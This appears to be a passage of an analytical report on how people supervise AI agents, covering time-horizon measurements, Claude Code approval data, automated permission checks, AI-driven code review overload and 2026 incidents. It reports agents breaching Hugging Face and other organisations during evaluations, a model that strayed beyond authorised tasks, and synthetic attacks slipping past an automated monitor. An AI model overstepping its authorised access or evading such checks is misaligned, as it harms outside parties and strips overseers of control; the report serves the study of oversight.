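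The longest measurements are the least certain. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One reason is that few of the tasks are long. The January set had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the task times might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

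A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

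METR states that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. People often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can safely run alone. A model with a five-hour horizon might need only an hour for a task that takes a person five hours, and it would fail about half of such tasks. Someone still has to find out which ones failed, and that is likely to take longer when each task contains more work.

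The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In another note from January, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. It put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents complete far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. He bases this on figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He is a commentator who takes no part in either company's research, but METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

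METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

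AI agents have improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as code that must pass a test. Automatic checks can replace some of a supervisor's attention on these tasks, but not on questions such as whether a research project was worth starting. Agents are also weaker at such questions.

### How new and experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed account of what people let agents do. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models, so it was studying its own product. It analysed records from Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and from other companies' software that uses its models. To protect privacy, it had Claude classify the records instead of letting researchers read them.

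Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The increase was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. This supports the view that autonomy depends on permission as well as capability, though the number of users and the kinds of work they did also changed over this period.

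New users typically kept the default setting, which requires them to approve each action. More experienced users were more likely both to approve every action automatically and to interrupt the agent.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Approved all actions automatically | About 20% of sessions (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% of sessions (users with about 750 sessions) |
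| Interrupted the agent while it worked | 5% of turns (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% of turns |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, and noted in a heading that these users "don't intervene much more often".

The kind of oversight has changed. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions in each of 100 turns. A user who approves every action can stop any of the 2,000 actions before it happens. A user who lets the agent work and interrupts nine turns may stop it only after it has done something wrong. But the second user has time to consider whether the whole approach makes sense, which is hard to judge from one command at a time.

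It is harder to tell whether there is less oversight overall. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per minute than less experienced users' 5%. Many interruptions are also not corrections. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in only about 3% of turns. The study did not count the mistakes each group missed, which would settle the question. It also compared groups by experience, so the users who approved everything may not be the ones who interrupted most.

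Anthropic's internal use gives some support to the more hopeful interpretation, that people intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes and not because they have lost control of it. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so it could have counted a task as a success because it failed to recognise a mistake.

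The agent's questions provide another check. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The agent in Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game also learned to ask selectively, but its supervisor was another model, while Claude Code was asking real users. Anthropic acknowledges that some of Claude Code's questions may have been unnecessary and that it may not have asked at the right moments.

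Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where approving every step is less practical. These shares are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

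Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, or one in every 125 on average. If these actions could be identified in advance, a supervisor would have far less to check, and a designer could require approval only for them.

### Permission requests and restricted environments

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking for permission by default in Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those that seem destructive or irreversible. The agent can then find another way or ask the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

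Anthropic's case for the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of the old permission requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. People evidently can object to an agent's proposals when they are asked about something large enough to think about, and not dozens of times a day.

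Many users had already turned off permission requests on their own. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic found in a separate report that the average user now spends 20 hours a week with the tool. At that level of use, even a brief interruption for each command would add up.

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

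The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers rejected only six that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the automated check alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

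This is strong evidence that when people are asked for approval repeatedly, their oversight can become nominal. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the testers had formal authority because they could refuse, but the agent usually had real authority. However, the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a deleted file, so the experiment may underestimate how careful people are at work. It also measured only missed dangers, not false alarms. An automated check could catch nearly every dangerous command by also blocking half of the safe ones, and the comparison would not show this.

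Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged harmless sessions more often under the automated check, which would lower its percentage even if the check prevented no harm.

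The automated check also missed some of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo held back some of the attacks until the final test, so the improvement did not come only from learning the examples. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

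Running more actions can cancel out the benefit of a better check. In the testers' experiment, people missed 86% of dangerous commands and the automated check missed 11%. If an agent proposes dangerous commands at a constant rate, a company could run nearly eight times as many actions under the automated check before more dangerous commands got through in total than under human review. The same thing happened to waiting times in the fan-out model when a company used better robots to expand its fleet.

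Another way to reduce permission requests is to use a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which an agent can change certain files and run programs but cannot reach anything outside. The user does not need to approve actions that can only affect the sandbox. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use, but it did not compare harm with and without sandboxing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but says it needs a lot of maintenance, because people have to configure it for each new capability.

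A sandbox, much like a fenced track for a driverless metro, can give an agent more freedom without giving it more ways to cause harm, which would move the trade-off frontier outwards. A direct test would give agents the same tasks inside and outside a sandbox, then count the requests, the harmful actions and the tasks left unfinished for lack of access. The closest thing to such a test has been done on the automated check. It shows that approving every command was well inside the frontier, since another arrangement gave the agent more autonomy and stopped more dangerous commands.

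But part of that gain comes from replacing a person with an automated check. The check resembles the protective circuits on the Therac-20, which prevented overdoses without the operator noticing any danger. People still write the check's rules and can change them, but they see fewer of the agent's actions and may understand less about how it works.

### Code written faster than people can review it

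In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened there, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company provided the data but took no part in the analysis.

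| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. It rose most among developers who used AI heavily, and the pull requests became larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, He et al. compared them with their colleagues in the same months, and attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to AI.

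The company also had more developers submitting work, and the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Of every 100 pull requests before the change, about 89 had a human review and 11 had none. For every 100 before, there were 310 after, of which about 211 had a human review and 99 had none. Reviewers were doing much more work, yet the number of pull requests that no other person had checked was about nine times as large.

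Reviewers also handled most of the extra load by approving without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, especially if the change is simple. But reviewers whose workload has doubled have less time for each change, and Aghion and Tirole's overloaded manager would also approve silently.

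He and colleagues describe the rate at which pull requests were merged as essentially flat, although the share rejected or abandoned rose from 9% to 15%. The share that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after their AI-written code was merged, developers were no more likely to open a pull request fixing a bug than one adding a feature.

These figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, because if the company had begun shipping code that constantly broke, somebody would have had to undo or repair it. But the figures cannot show that review was still good. The merge rate is how often reviewers approve code, so a reviewer who approves everything produces a rate of 100%. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it.

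Suppose careful reviewers approve four faulty changes in every 100, and people later notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2%. If hurried reviewers approve eight faulty changes and people notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, but six faulty changes remain instead of two. Some of the worst problems take the longest to appear. A security flaw may do no damage until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody understands may cause trouble only when somebody has to change it.

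When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same person in the same month, those with the company's AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. So the loss of human review affected the company's code in general, because everyone was competing for the same reviewers' time.

The pattern is less uniform in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the median gap between these and AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. The review rate for contributors classed as operators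 of agent fleets fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of the low rate reflects how they already worked.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their joint work with AI approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Projects normally check newcomers' work more carefully. Small or routine changes, which need less review, may explain part of this.

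The company that He and colleagues studied could have kept its old standard by training more reviewers or by letting agents write less code. It chose automated review, which is cheaper. Human review takes longer as the amount of code grows, so a company that wants a person to read every change gives up some of the speed it bought the agents for. It can use its reviewers' time better by deciding in advance which changes need a person, as He and colleagues recommend, and by measuring how many planted faults the reviewers find.

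### Whether agents came before their safeguards

People began using agents with safeguards in place, but evidence that the safeguards worked often came later. Claude Code asked for permission by default, and many people had relied on those requests for months before Anthropic's results from the 1,053 testers appeared. Ben Green proposed that a government agency using algorithms should show that its form of oversight works before using it. A similar rule for agents would have required this test first.

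Most developers of AI agents publish little about safety testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and none from outside testers for 23. Developers may have run tests they did not publish, but customers have only the published results when they decide how closely to supervise an agent.

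*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the EU wrote its AI Act, including Article 14, before agents were in wide use. It argues that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems that people intend to leave unattended, and that regulators lack ways to monitor agents continuously and intervene.

Some of the clearest failures happened before release. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated the incident at the end of August and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face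 disclosed it.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. In both companies' cases, people could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, but they found out too late to prevent the harm. In the comparison of times drawn from Wiener's argument, the step that took too long was noticing the problem.

AI companies then paused some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused training and most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in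 October, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

OpenAI had also described a more limited response in July, when it paused a long-running model and later restored some access with added monitoring. Uber similarly returned its cars to a short, slow route with more supervision after the Tempe crash. Such steps reduce autonomy until people have better control, and a company can reverse them gradually as it learns whether the new monitoring works.

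The pauses show that these companies still controlled whether their systems ran. They are weaker evidence of control over a running agent, because a pause prevents further incidents but doesn't undo the harm already done. The companies themselves also decided when to pause and resume. Meanwhile, agents in ordinary use continued to gain autonomy. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its automated check would replace individual approvals by default in most Claude apps, including apps for non-programmers.

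### Self-reported evidence, mostly from software

Most of these figures come from companies describing their own products. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and customers who leave it running longer can get more work from it, so the company benefits if people believe fewer approvals are safe. It has published some unflattering facts, such as how many users skip permission checks altogether. But outsiders cannot inspect the underlying sessions, and companies choose which measurements to release. Naam says he used little data from Anthropic in his comparison because it had not published the kind of detail OpenAI had. The study by He and colleagues is independent of the company it examined, but the researchers cannot share the company's data or name it.

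The evidence is also recent. Anthropic's study of autonomy covers a few months in late 2025 and early 2026, and its models are no longer the newest. A few months is long enough to see users approve more automatically, but too short to show whether programmers lose the ability to judge code after years of letting agents write it, as Bainbridge's argument would predict.

Software work accounts for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled and almost all use of Claude Code. It is unusually easy to supervise because programmers can test code before releasing it, compare it with the previous version and often restore that version if the new one fails. Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take much of the effort and expertise needed to do it.

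A small experiment outside software went less well. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better there with improved oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive and was meant to supervise the first. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the same system in its newsroom, the system lost over $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation 5. The newsroom staff had good reason to look for requests that both agents would accept.
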